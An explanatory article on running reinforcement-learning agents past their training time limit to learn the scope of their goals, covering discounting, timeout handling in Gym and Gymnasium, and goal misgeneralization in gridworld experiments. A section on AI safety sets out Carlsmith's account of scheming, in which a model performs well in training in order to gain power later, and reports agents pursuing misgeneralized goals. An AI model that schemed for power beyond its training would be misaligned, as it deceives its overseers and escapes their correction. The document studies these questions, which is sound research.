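# Running reinforcement-learning agents past their training time limit to find the scope of their goals

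## What it means to run an agent past its time limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. At every step the agent observes the situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

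Training mostly happens in episodes, which are runs of the agent from a start state to an end or a reset. Some episodes end for reasons inside the environment, such as the robot falling over or the player losing the game. Others could go on forever, so engineers set a time limit, a number of steps T after which they stop the run and begin a new one. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two uses of such a limit. In some tasks it is part of the problem, and the agent should do as well as it can in exactly T steps. In others the designers want a policy that would work indefinitely, and they use a limit in training because frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations.

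Running an agent past its time limit is a simple test of its goal scope, the stretch of time whose outcomes count for its goal. Researchers switch off learning in a trained agent, remove the limit of T steps and let the run continue to step T+1 and beyond. A robot that trained to run forward for 1,000 steps may have learned to get as far as possible by step 1,000, or just to get as far as possible. For most of those 1,000 steps, the two goals produce much the same behaviour, but after that the behaviour might differ.

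### The return and the discount

Training pushes the agent towards a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Usually a discount, a number γ between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to its distance:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99 the next reward counts in full, one 70 steps away counts for half, and one 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight (0.99 to the power 299 is roughly 0.05). If the time limit belongs to the task, the sum stops at T:

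$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

The objective an agent trains on depends on whether the learning algorithm treats the cut at the time limit T as the end of all reward or as an interruption. Pardo and colleagues consider it a common mistake to treat a cut made for convenience as a real end.

For much of an episode, it hardly matters whether the return is cut off at the time limit. Suppose T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and the reward is steady. Rewards after the limit would make up about 0.01% of the uncut return at step 100, about 5% at step 700 and about 60% at step 950. Experimenters therefore have to look near the limit to see its effect. The discount also sets an effective horizon of its own. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls the apparent absence of a horizon under a constant discount an illusion, because near rewards dominate the sum. It adds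 that for any such effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### Four things an agent may have learned

The agent may have learned a fixed deadline, so that only outcomes up to a set step count matter to it, much as a tenant may care about the boiler only until the lease ends. The deadline is implicit if the agent picked it up from training without being told about the limit. Or the agent may have learned a rolling horizon, which always covers the next k steps, like that of someone who plans a week ahead every day.

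*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines both a deadline and a rolling horizon exactly, calling them "fixed lifetime" and "constant horizon". With a deadline m, an agent at step s gives a reward at step t a weight of 1 if t < m and 0 otherwise, regardless of s. With a rolling horizon of k steps, the weight is 1 if t − s < k and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on how far away the reward is.

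The agent's goal may also have no end, so that every later step counts, even if each counts less than the one before. Or the agent may have no goal. For example, a simulated walker that swings one leg forward whenever the other foot touches the ground can earn plenty of reward without representing the distance it has covered.

After the time limit, an agent will do roughly one of four things. It will keep pursuing its task at about the same rate, repeat a cycle of actions without progress, get gradually worse, or collapse at once. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

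| What the agent learned | Continued pursuit | Looping | Gradual degradation | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline at T | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rolling horizon | Expected while skill lasts | Possible where postponing always looks best over k steps | Only if skill fails | Only if skill fails |
| Unbounded goal | Expected while skill lasts | Only if the loop pays or skill fails | Only if skill fails | Only if skill fails |
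| Reactions with no goal | Expected where new situations resemble training | Likely where the same observation comes round again | Expected as situations drift from training | Expected where situations change abruptly |

No column of the table singles out one row, mostly because of the phrase "skill fails". Running past T can take the agent off-distribution, into situations unlike those in training, where it can fail in two ways. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal, from capability failure, in which it simply fails to take useful actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or the case counts as a capability failure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023)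 notes that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, because a wrong goal may itself lead to capability failure. A robot that falls over at step T+20 could have a goal with a deadline, or it could have ended up in a posture it never practised.

### Where to look for a deadline

The top row of the table differs from the others because a fixed deadline rules out no behavior after the deadline. At step T the sum $G_{t:T}$ has no terms left, so every action has a value of zero. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that has a fixed lifetime of m steps and "does not care what happens after that". In theory, an arbitrary rule breaks such ties, but a trained network takes whatever action it happens to compute, which could well continue its earlier behavior. An agent whose goal ends exactly at the deadline might therefore keep behaving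 the same way for ten thousand more steps.

The clearest signs that an agent has a deadline come before the time limit, T. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 at every step afterwards. Suppose the episode lasts ten steps. A jump on the last step earns 1 in total, a jump on the ninth earns 0, and any earlier jump loses. An agent with a deadline at step ten should therefore wait nine steps and then jump. An agent with an unbounded goal and a discount of 0.99, or with a rolling horizon of three steps or more, should never jump. A jump on the last step and no earlier is thus good evidence of a deadline, and we can observe it without running the agent past the limit.

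Less artificial tasks show the same effect. In another of their examples, a car waits behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and can overtake at a 10% risk of a crash. An agent that knows the time remaining learns to take it into account when deciding whether to overtake. A simulated hopping robot that also knows the time remaining learns to throw itself forward as time runs out.

This assumes that the agent can tell how much time has passed. If its observations include neither a clock nor a clue such as the distance covered, step 2 and step 999 may look identical to it, and the best it can do in the Last Moment problem is to stay put. So if the agent's behavior doesn't change near the time limit, that is only weak evidence against a deadline in its goal, unless the agent could tell when the deadline was.

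### What continued pursuit leaves open

An agent that keeps collecting reward past the training time limit T did not necessarily care about those later steps all along. It may have a rolling horizon, meaning that at each step it cares only about the next k steps. With k = 10 and T = 100, such an agent gives no weight at step 50 to anything beyond step 60. At step 150, it gives weight to the steps up to 160. It will run forever, even though it gave no weight to anything after the limit until a few steps before reaching it.

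Lattimore and Hutter describe an extreme case. Their agent plans two steps ahead, and at each step it can take a one-off reward or move on to a slightly larger one. The rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on. At the first step it moves on, planning to take the 2/3 next. At the second step it can see the 3/4, so it moves on again. It keeps doing this forever and never collects a reward. An observer would see endless, orderly activity, even though the agent never planned more than two steps ahead. In the same environment, an agent with a constant discount eventually stops and takes its reward.

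Evidence that an agent cares about steps after T has to come from a choice to give up something before T for the sake of something after it. Continuing to act past T is not such evidence, because the agent gives up nothing by doing so.

### Why goal scope matters for AI safety

Whether an agent's goals extend past its training time limit matters little for a hopping robot, and interest in the question comes largely from worries about more capable systems. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. He estimated a probability of about 25% that scheming would arise if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed model on varied long tasks, assuming the model was somewhat better than human level and aware of its own situation. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond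 the training episode, since otherwise it would gain nothing from having power later.

The meaning of "episode" therefore matters, and Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of the word. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because consequences after 1 July can't have influenced any update. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit developers choose to reward and call an episode, such as a game of chess.

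An agent can learn to give up reward in one episode and so increase reward in the next, even when training ignores reward from later episodes. Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day counting as an episode. A basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned more, learned to take the point. Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, sometimes settled on giving almost 90% of the time.

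A time limit T marks the end of an intuitive episode, but whether it also marks the end of the incentivized episode depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms use bootstrapping, which trains the agent's value estimate (its prediction of future reward) on its own estimate for the next state. If they also bootstrap at the time limit, the reward expected after the limit affects training even though the run never gets there. Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode excludes influence through predictions, so by that definition an agent that learns in this way to keep going indefinitely has a beyond-episode goal, as its designers intended.

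A reader of Carlsmith's section objected that the whole concept is confused. The reader argued that the definition identifies which period creates the incentives but cannot settle what that period incentivizes, since developers could reward present signs of caring about the distant future. Carlsmith accepts a similar case, in which developers reward a model now for actions that seem likely to raise long-run profits, but he still calls the resulting goal beyond-episode.

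He sees two routes to such goals. In the first, a model acquires one independently of any incentive to scheme. Training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes may produce the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, because the two goals earn the same reward. On this view, goals have no time limit by default, and adding one takes extra work. But training doesn't directly push the model towards the longer-term goal, and it penalises that goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward within the episode. A model with five minutes for a maths problem loses reward if it uses them to write a letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Developers can also offer the model more coins later in exchange for coins now, and train it not to accept.

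The second route requires a model that understands its training. Training makes the model's goal longer-term because such a goal would give it a reason to perform well. Carlsmith doubts that this happens easily, since training moves in tiny steps that must each improve the reward, and a small tweak would hardly turn someone who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future. He does not rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve have misled people before, as with the evolution of the eye. The simple agents in the rollout experiments do not understand their own training, so those experiments are relevant only to the first route.

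Carlsmith notes that a model may measure time in simulated steps or keystrokes, and that a limit in those units need not correspond to calendar time once the model acts in the real world. He also suspects, without claiming a firm argument, that longer training episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because they build habits of reasoning about distant consequences.

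A related dispute concerns the scope of goals in models that pursue reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, and treats other targets, such as being deployed, as comparably plausible. The argument for a narrow scope is that a model that helps other episodes at its own expense loses reward wherever episodes interact, and that reasoning about other episodes takes effort. The argument for a wide scope is that pretraining text tends to describe an AI as one entity with one name, so a model may take "its" reward to include what every copy earns. If training episodes don't interact, little would correct this interpretation.

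## A simulated hopping robot trained with and without a clock

The robot that throws itself forward as its time runs out comes from experiments in which Pardo and colleagues changed how training handles episodes that the time limit cuts off. They published a symposium version in 2017 and a revised conference version in 2018, and the two report different runs. The larger experiments all use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one that produces the value estimate. Training shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than the value estimate predicted.

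### Three ways to handle the last step

The algorithm improves its value estimate one step at a time. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s' and earns a reward r, the algorithm computes a target and moves its estimate for s towards it. On an ordinary step the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$$

which is the reward just earned plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the episode ends because the robot fell over, no further reward can follow, and the target is just r. The three set-ups that Pardo and colleagues compare differ in what they do at a timeout, when only the time limit stops the run.

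| Set-up | Does the agent see a clock? | Target at a timeout | What the agent should maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout as a real ending | No | $r$ | Reward up to T, without seeing T approach |
| Remaining time as an input | Yes | $r$ | Reward up to T |
| Bootstrapping through the timeout | No | $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s')$ | Reward without end |

With a clock, the value estimate also depends on the steps left, so the ordinary target becomes $r + \gamma \hat{v}(s', T-t-1)$. PPO combines estimates over several steps instead of looking one step ahead, but the choice at the timeout is still whether to count the value of the last state.

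In the first set-up, the agent can't tell apart states that differ only in the time left, a problem Pardo and colleagues call state-aliasing. Take a cart that balances a pole and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Without a discount, an upright pole is worth 900 with 900 steps left and 1 with 1 step left, but the two observations are identical, so the algorithm learns a single estimate that averages over them. On a task of this kind, with T = 1,000, the agent with a clock learned an estimate that fell steadily as the limit approached, while the agent without one learned a constant.

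To the agent without a clock, timeouts seem random and can happen in any state. The chance of a timeout in a given state depends on the agent's own behavior. If it never leaves its starting state, it times out there once every T steps, and if it always leaves at once, it never times out there.

Bootstrapping through the timeout removes the conflict. If the objective has no end, an upright pole is worth the same at step 100 as at step 999, so a clock would add nothing. The method needs a reliable value estimate for the state in which the run stopped. Since the agent never sees what follows step T, that estimate has to come from other episodes in which it passed through similar states at an earlier step. Pardo and colleagues therefore advise randomising the starting states. Under all three set-ups, the robot gets no training in states it can only reach after step T.

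### The Last Moment problem with ten steps

In the Last Moment problem, a jump from state A into the trap B earns 1 and then loses 1 on every later step. In a ten-step episode without a discount, the best plan is therefore to wait nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1. An agent with a clock can learn this plan by working backwards from the last step. With one step left, jumping is better than staying, so the value of A becomes 1. With two steps left, jumping earns 0 in total, while staying leads to a state worth 1, so the agent stays. Staying is better at every earlier step for the same reason.

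If a tester then lets the run continue for ten more steps, the agent loses 1 per step and ends with a total of −9. B has no exit, so the agent makes no choices there. Its losses are therefore not evidence about its goals after step ten, even though on a graph of the score they look like a collapse right after the time limit.

An agent that bootstraps through the timeout with a discount of 0.99 learns that B is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Jumping is then worth 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent stays in A. Jumping would be better only if the discount were below 0.5. The agent that has no clock and treats timeouts as endings can also do no better than to stay in A. Over twenty steps, both agents stay in A and score 0, although the first trained on an objective without an end and the second on one that ended at step ten.

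### Two goals and three steps

The second task is a small grid with a goal in each of two opposite corners, one worth 50 and the other 20. The agent starts in a random cell. Each move costs 1, standing still is free, and the episode ends at a goal or after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained their agents with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number for every cell and action instead of using a neural network. Poor generalisation by a network therefore can't explain a failure in this task.

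The same rewards produced three policies. The agent with a clock heads for the closest goal if it has enough steps left, and otherwise stands still. The agent without a clock, trained to treat a timeout as a real ending, always heads for the closest goal, however far away it is. The agent that bootstraps through the timeout always heads for the goal worth 50.

The difference comes from the update rules. The table shows the value each agent assigns to a cell at a given distance from the 50-point goal, using a discount of 0.99 and ignoring the smaller goal.

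| Set-up | 1 move away | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout as a real ending, no clock | 49 | 31.3 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Clock, with three steps left | 49 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapping through the timeout | 49 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 43.1 |

A cell four moves away is worth nothing to an agent that has three steps, but the agent without a clock puts it at 12. One in three of its moves happens on the last step, so the algorithm adds the value of the next cell two times out of three:

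$$v(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 0.99 \cdot v(s')$$

In this way the goal's value spreads to cells from which the agent could never reach the goal in time. Pardo and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen with methods that learn from complete returns, without bootstrapping. Those methods would still fail the Last Moment problem without a clock.

The factor of 2/3 acts as an extra discount. Each step multiplies later value by 0.66 instead of 0.99, which is why this agent prefers the near goal to the rich one. The unseen deadline has left the agent with something closer to a short horizon that moves along with it. For a time limit of T steps, the factor is roughly 1 − 1/T, assuming that the agent meets the same states at all times in the episode. A discount of 0.99 normally gives an effective horizon, defined as 1/(1 − γ), of about 100 steps. Mistakenly counting timeouts as endings would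 shorten it to about 34 steps with T = 50, 75 with T = 300 and 91 with T = 1,000.

Suppose a tester extends the run and starts each agent four moves from the 50-point goal and further from the other. The agent without a clock reaches the goal on step four and collects its 50 points. Its training never gave credit for anything after step three, and its persistence is a by-product of the leak, although it looks as if it had cared about step four all along. The bootstrapping agent also arrives on step four, but its training did count the later steps.

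The agent with a clock has stood still from the start. It walks straight to the goal if it starts one cell closer, although a tester who only saw it stand still might think it had lost interest or never learned the way. Its behavior on step four isn't defined, because it has a separate table of values for each time step and there are only three. The tester could reuse the last table or go back to the first, and either way the agent would stand still for good. An agent with a rolling horizon of three steps would do the same.

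### What the clock changes in larger tasks

In the driving example, the driver has 15 steps to reach the exit, nine slots ahead. At each step, waiting in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot, while overtaking has an 80% chance but also a 10% risk of a crash. A driver who only waits has about a 30% chance of reaching the exit in time, and one who always overtakes has about a 35% chance of covering the nine slots without crashing, so the best policy mixes the two.

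Unlike the agent with a clock, agents without one could learn only a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position. Pardo and colleagues found that different random seeds led to different mixtures, none of them optimal. With no time limit and no discount, waiting always gets the car to the exit eventually, so a driver that overtakes more as time runs out is acting on a deadline.

Pardo and colleagues also trained PPO with and without the clock on 19 standard simulated control tasks, such as walking, reaching and balancing. The clock improved performance on many of them. Without it, agents often did as well at first but then stopped improving, because more skilled agents reach the time limit more often and so train on more of the conflicting targets. Without discounting, the agents that had no clock often got drastically worse during training.

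### The photo finish

The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for each step it stays upright. The episode ends if its height drops below 0.7 metres. Pardo and colleagues trained it with a time limit of T = 300 steps. The agent with a clock reliably learned to leap forward just before step 300 to gain some extra distance, which they call a "photo finish". The agent without a clock didn't learn to do this. When they also removed the discount, that agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

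Pardo and colleagues note that the leap would end in a fall if the run continued. They infer this from the robot's final pose and report no run of this agent past step 300. The inference is hard to doubt, though, because the robot is already toppling forward at the time limit.

A tester who ran this agent to step 1,000 would see it hop well for 300 steps and then fall over. The fall is part of a skilled plan, the photo finish, though a clumsy robot that had never practised what comes after step 300 might fall the same way. The agent chose the plan before the limit, and by step 301 it can't undo that choice, even if its goal were to go on hopping. Its behavior after the limit therefore shows little that its last few steps before the limit didn't already show. Those steps differ from ordinary hopping in a way that depends on the clock, which a robot that simply stumbles would have no reason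 to produce.

### Hopping for two hours

The same robot can hop for much longer if training bootstraps through the timeout. In the 2017 version, Pardo and colleagues trained hoppers with 40 random seeds on episodes of at most 200 steps, then tested them on runs of up to a million steps, which is over two hours of simulated hopping. The bootstrapping agent reached the millionth step seven times. Ordinary PPO, which treats timeouts as endings, never got past 7,238 steps.

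These are real rollouts past the time limit, and they show that a policy trained on short episodes can keep working for 5,000 times as long. How often this happens is less clear. Each agent was tested every 10,240 training steps, so seven occasions are a small share of all the tests, and the paper's wording leaves open whether the seven came from different seeds. Even at its highest, the average length of a test run was a few tens of thousands of steps, so most runs ended in a fall long before the millionth step.

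Those falls happened even though nothing in the agents' training set a deadline. An agent that bootstraps through the timeout should value step 5,000 as much as step 50, so if it falls at step 5,000, it has lost the skill, perhaps because small errors built up. Ordinary PPO's training counted nothing after step 200, but one agent trained that way kept hopping for 36 times as long. So how long an agent hops is not a reliable sign of whether its training set a deadline.

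For the 2018 version, Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper and a two-legged walker on episodes of 300 steps, again with test runs of up to a million steps. For comparison, they trained ordinary PPO with its usual limit of 1,000 steps. The agent that bootstraps through the timeout did clearly better on both robots, and Pardo and colleagues conclude that training on short interactions is enough.

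The score in this version is the discounted sum of rewards, which depends very little on what happens late in a run. With a discount of 0.99 and a steady reward, everything after step 1,000 makes up about 0.004% of the score, so a robot that falls at step 1,000 would score almost the same as one that hops for two hours. The result shows that bootstrapping produced better hoppers and walkers over the first few hundred steps. The evidence that they last comes from the run lengths in the 2017 version.

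### Pushing a cube past the time limit

In a third task, running past the time limit puts the agent in less unfamiliar situations. A ball has to push a cube onto a target. When the cube touches the target, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the target moves to a new random place. Nothing in the environment ends the task. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000.

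Pardo and colleagues report in the 2017 version that the best run of the bootstrapping agent reached 36 targets, against 21 for ordinary PPO. Even 21 is far more than an agent could reach in 50 steps, although the ordinary PPO agent's training had treated step 50 as the end of all reward. A new target puts the agent in much the same position as the start of a new episode, so a policy that can push the cube to one target can do it again and again, without valuing the second target while it pushes towards the first. Reaching many targets is therefore good evidence of the agent's skill but tells us little about the scope of its goals.

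The gap between the two agents also shows that mishandled timeouts can damage skill. Ordinary PPO got worse at this task as training went on. Pardo and colleagues also tested experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that a badly chosen size for this store could ruin learning in a grid task with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the problem, then nearly eliminated it by bootstrapping through the timeouts. They attribute the problem to timeouts happening in different places as the agent's behavior changes, which makes old records of endings misleading. Poor performance after the limit may therefore just be a result of poor learning during training.

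### A clock that runs off its scale

The agents with a clock receive the remaining time as an extra number in their observations. The 2017 version scales it from 1 at the start of the episode to 0 at the end, and the 2018 version scales it between −1 and 1. The choice hardly matters within an episode, but past the time limit the number leaves the range the network was trained on. At twice the limit, it would reach −1 on the 2017 scale and either 3 or −3 on the 2018 scale, depending on which end stands for the start.

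Training doesn't determine how the network responds to a clock value outside the range it was trained on. Two networks can choose the same actions for every value between −1 and 1 but different actions at 1.2, because no training reward depended on what they did there. A hopper given such a value might keep hopping, freeze or fall, and none of these outcomes would reveal much about its goal.

The tester can avoid the strange values by holding the clock still, but must choose a value to hold it at. SB3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature*, part of a library of reinforcement-learning tools, contains a clock input modelled on that of Pardo and colleagues, with a test mode that keeps the clock constant. The mode is meant to check that the agent hasn't just memorised a fixed sequence of actions to play out by the clock. Pardo and colleagues had noted that this can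 happen, since in a task with a fixed start and no randomness the time alone is enough to determine the right action. The description of the test mode gives the constant as zero, meaning that no time is left, but the code sets it to 1, meaning that the whole episode lies ahead. A hopper that has learned to leap as time runs out should leap at zero and keep hopping at 1.

Even without a clock input, networks with a memory could in principle keep time by counting their own steps.

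A clock can show the agent either the time left or the time elapsed. Pardo and colleagues point out that the two carry the same information if the limit T never changes, but they chose the time left because it also works when the limit varies. The Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers*, which documents ready-made additions to reinforcement-learning environments, includes a clock that counts elapsed steps. An agent with that clock can't tell that a tester has changed the limit.

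### How toolkits treat time limits now

Pardo and colleagues built their tasks with Gym, OpenAI's library of standard environments. Gym used a single signal, "done", to mark the end of an episode, whether the robot had fallen or time had run out. A separate field recorded the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four web search results for tutorials on a popular algorithm in July 2022 handled timeouts correctly.

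Since version 0.26 the library has returned two signals. Termination means that the task itself has ended, and truncation means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the run short. The maintainers considered designs that would have kept old programs running, and rejected them because those programs would have gone on ignoring the difference without any error. The correct target, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* sets it out, is

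$$y = r + \gamma \,(1 - \text{terminated}) \,\hat{v}(s')$$

where "terminated" is 1 if the task has ended and 0 otherwise. A timeout from outside the task leaves it at 0, so the algorithm bootstraps. If the time limit is part of the task, it counts as a termination, and the agent's observations should then include the time left.

Whether the end of a run counts as termination or truncation affects what an agent learns to do near it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent isn't penalized for driving in a way that makes the car crash just after the line. If it counts as truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but somewhat slower before the line.

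Anyone planning to run an agent past its training time limit needs to know how the training code handled timeouts, since older code often treated them as real endings by accident.

How much the accident matters depends on the length of the episode. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, including the hopper, to compare dozens of design choices. Special handling of timeouts made no visible difference to performance. They think this is probably because the limit was long, at 1,000 steps, and they advise that long limits need no special treatment. That fits the rough calculation above, in which the mistake shortens the effective horizon by only about 9% with T = 1,000. In GitHub's *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, a reply to a user who reported the problem also suggests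 that the difference is usually small. But Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the return over training-style episodes, so their result doesn't show whether the two kinds of agent would behave alike after the limit.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did extend the runs in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to bring its fingertip to a target and stay there. Two of their three reward schemes used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps and rewarded the agent for every step the fingertip spent inside the target. The third gave a reward of −1 for every step and ended the episode as soon as the fingertip reached the target with almost no speed. They trained 30 agents under each scheme and tested them on runs of 5,000 steps.

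The agents from the third scheme reached the target two to three times as fast. They also stayed inside it longer than the agents that had been rewarded for staying. Their successful training episodes had ended as soon as they reached the target, so nothing after that had affected their reward. The most likely explanation is that an arm that arrives almost at rest tends to stay where it is.

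## A gridworld agent trained on 25 steps and tested on 200

The hopper and the cube-pushing ball faced the same task after the time limit as before it, but in Monster Gridworld, a small game that Rohin Shah and colleagues built for *Goal Misgeneralization*, the best strategy changes partway through a long run. Testing an agent past the limit can therefore show what goal it is pursuing, as well as whether it can still pursue that goal competently.

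### Apples, shields and five monsters

The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid, all of which it can see, while five monsters chase it. It earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster touches it. If it is carrying a shield, it loses nothing, and the contact destroys both the shield and the monster.

Shields earn no reward by themselves. A shield is useful only while monsters remain, because it cancels a penalty and destroys a monster that could attack again. Each shield destroys one monster, so at most five shields can be useful. A good player collects shields first and collects only apples once the monsters are gone.

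Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on runs of 200 steps. For each training length they used ten random seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed, and dropped the best and worst seeds. Dropping the extremes keeps a single outlier from distorting the average, but it also hides how often training goes badly wrong.

The 200-step agents never went past their training limit, so they show what the others should have done. The 100-step agents behaved almost identically, collecting shields early and switching almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone. The 25-step agents also began with shields, but they kept collecting them after the monsters were gone and so got fewer apples. The video page for *Goal Misgeneralization* describes their switch to apples as incomplete.

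The rules "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters, then apples" lead to much the same behavior as long as monsters are around, and 25 steps are rarely enough to get rid of all five monsters. Training therefore did little to favor the second rule.

### Step 25 itself changes nothing

Shah and colleagues report no halt, loop or collapse at step 25. The agents' behavior went wrong when they ran out of monsters. They see the grid and the number of shields they hold but no clock, so their only hint of the time is how few monsters remain. Even if the 25-step agents had learned a deadline, this test might well have missed it.

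The agents' collecting useless shields isn't evidence of how far ahead they look, either. With no monsters left, a shield never brings any reward, so an agent that cared about the game's real reward would go for apples, whether it looked ahead five steps, 25, or more. An agent whose goal had ended at step 25 would have no reason to prefer apples or shields, so it might collect shields out of habit. But a simpler explanation for everything the agents did is that they learned to value shields too highly and nothing in training corrected them.

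The 100-step agents support this explanation. Running them past their own limit made almost no difference. They had already met grids without monsters in training, and such a grid looks the same at step 160 as at step 60. Shah and colleagues describe the shift that misled the 25-step agents as "induced solely by running the agent longer". The testers did change only the length of the run, but the extra steps mattered because they gave the agents time to kill the monsters.

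The two groups differ in more than the situations they had met, because the 25-step agents ran to eight times their training limit and the 100-step agents only to twice theirs. A tester could check whether this matters by starting a 25-step agent in a grid with no monsters. If it goes for shields on its first step, the number of steps can't be the reason.

Doubling the length of a run did more harm in *Tape* (2026), a benchmark built on cellular automata (cells that update by a fixed rule). *Tape* trains agents with a horizon of 32 steps and tests them at 64. It reports that performance drops by 10–20% and interprets this as a sign that the agents learned strategies that depend on the horizon. The evidence is weak, because even at 32 steps the agents succeeded in only about 4–8% of runs. On rules like those in training, success fell by about a twentieth, for example from 7.3% to 7.0%. The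 larger drop, of about 15%, appeared only on rules the agents hadn't seen, so here too most of the decline came from an unfamiliar situation combined with the extra steps.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a more demanding kind of extension, in which training an agent to reach nearby goals also makes it better at reaching distant ones. It proves that such policies exist and finds that some algorithms encourage them. Monster Gridworld doesn't require this, because an agent doesn't need to plan further ahead at step 150 than at step 10. The 100-step agents succeeded past their limit because their habits still worked, which doesn't show whether they could solve a longer problem.

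A companion experiment, Tree Gridworld, has no time limit. The agent earns reward for chopping trees and keeps learning throughout a single endless run. It learns to chop as fast as it can and drives the trees extinct, although it would earn more by leaving enough of them to regrow. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, adds that the trees eventually return and the agent recovers. The agent could not recover if extinction were permanent. An agent can thus carry a rule from a phase where it works into one where it fails, even when its training isn't divided into episodes.

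### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Shah and colleagues classify the 25-step agents as a case of goal misgeneralization, which requires that the agents could have done the intended task. They consider a model capable of a task in some setting if a developer can tune it to do the task well there in much less time than it would take to learn the task from scratch. Tuning can mean a little extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. The model's goal has misgeneralized if quick tuning would work but the untuned model competently does something else. If tuning would take about as long as training a new model, the model lacked the skill.

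An agent in a simulated 3D world illustrates the difference. Its task is to visit several large spheres in the right order, which changes from episode to episode. In training it shares the world with an expert bot that always knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. If testers flip the image the agent sees, it gets stuck, which is a capability failure. If they instead replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent follows that bot just as skilfully and scores far worse than it would by moving randomly, even though it can observe its rewards. Both tests produce poor scores, so the score alone can't distinguish the two kinds of failure.

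The two failures need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and an estimate of reward. A better world model should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward estimate is biased, a better model will also make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. In Monster Gridworld, an agent that found shorter paths would collect more useless shields.

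Shah and colleagues report no tuning run for Monster Gridworld, so they infer their classification from the agents' behavior. The inference is reasonable because walking to a shield takes the same skill as walking to an apple, and the 25-step agents still collect some apples. Teaching them to prefer apples in a grid without monsters should take much less training than teaching a new agent to move around and handle monsters.

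*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, offers a test that needs no further training. It asks whether a recorded run τ looks more like the work of an agent pursuing some reward R or of a "device" d, a fixed policy that optimises nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

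Here η is the weight given to each reward or device before seeing the run. If the score is low but the first number is larger on average, the goal has misgeneralized. In a small maze, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and about 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck from a new starting point. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger tasks, and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

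### Does quick tuning work after a time limit?

Suppose an agent stops making progress just after its limit T. A developer could reward it for carrying on and measure how much training it needs to make progress again. An agent that has a deadline but has kept its skill should need much less training than one that has lost the skill. Quick tuning could therefore serve as a control in an experiment on deadlines, though there are several complications.

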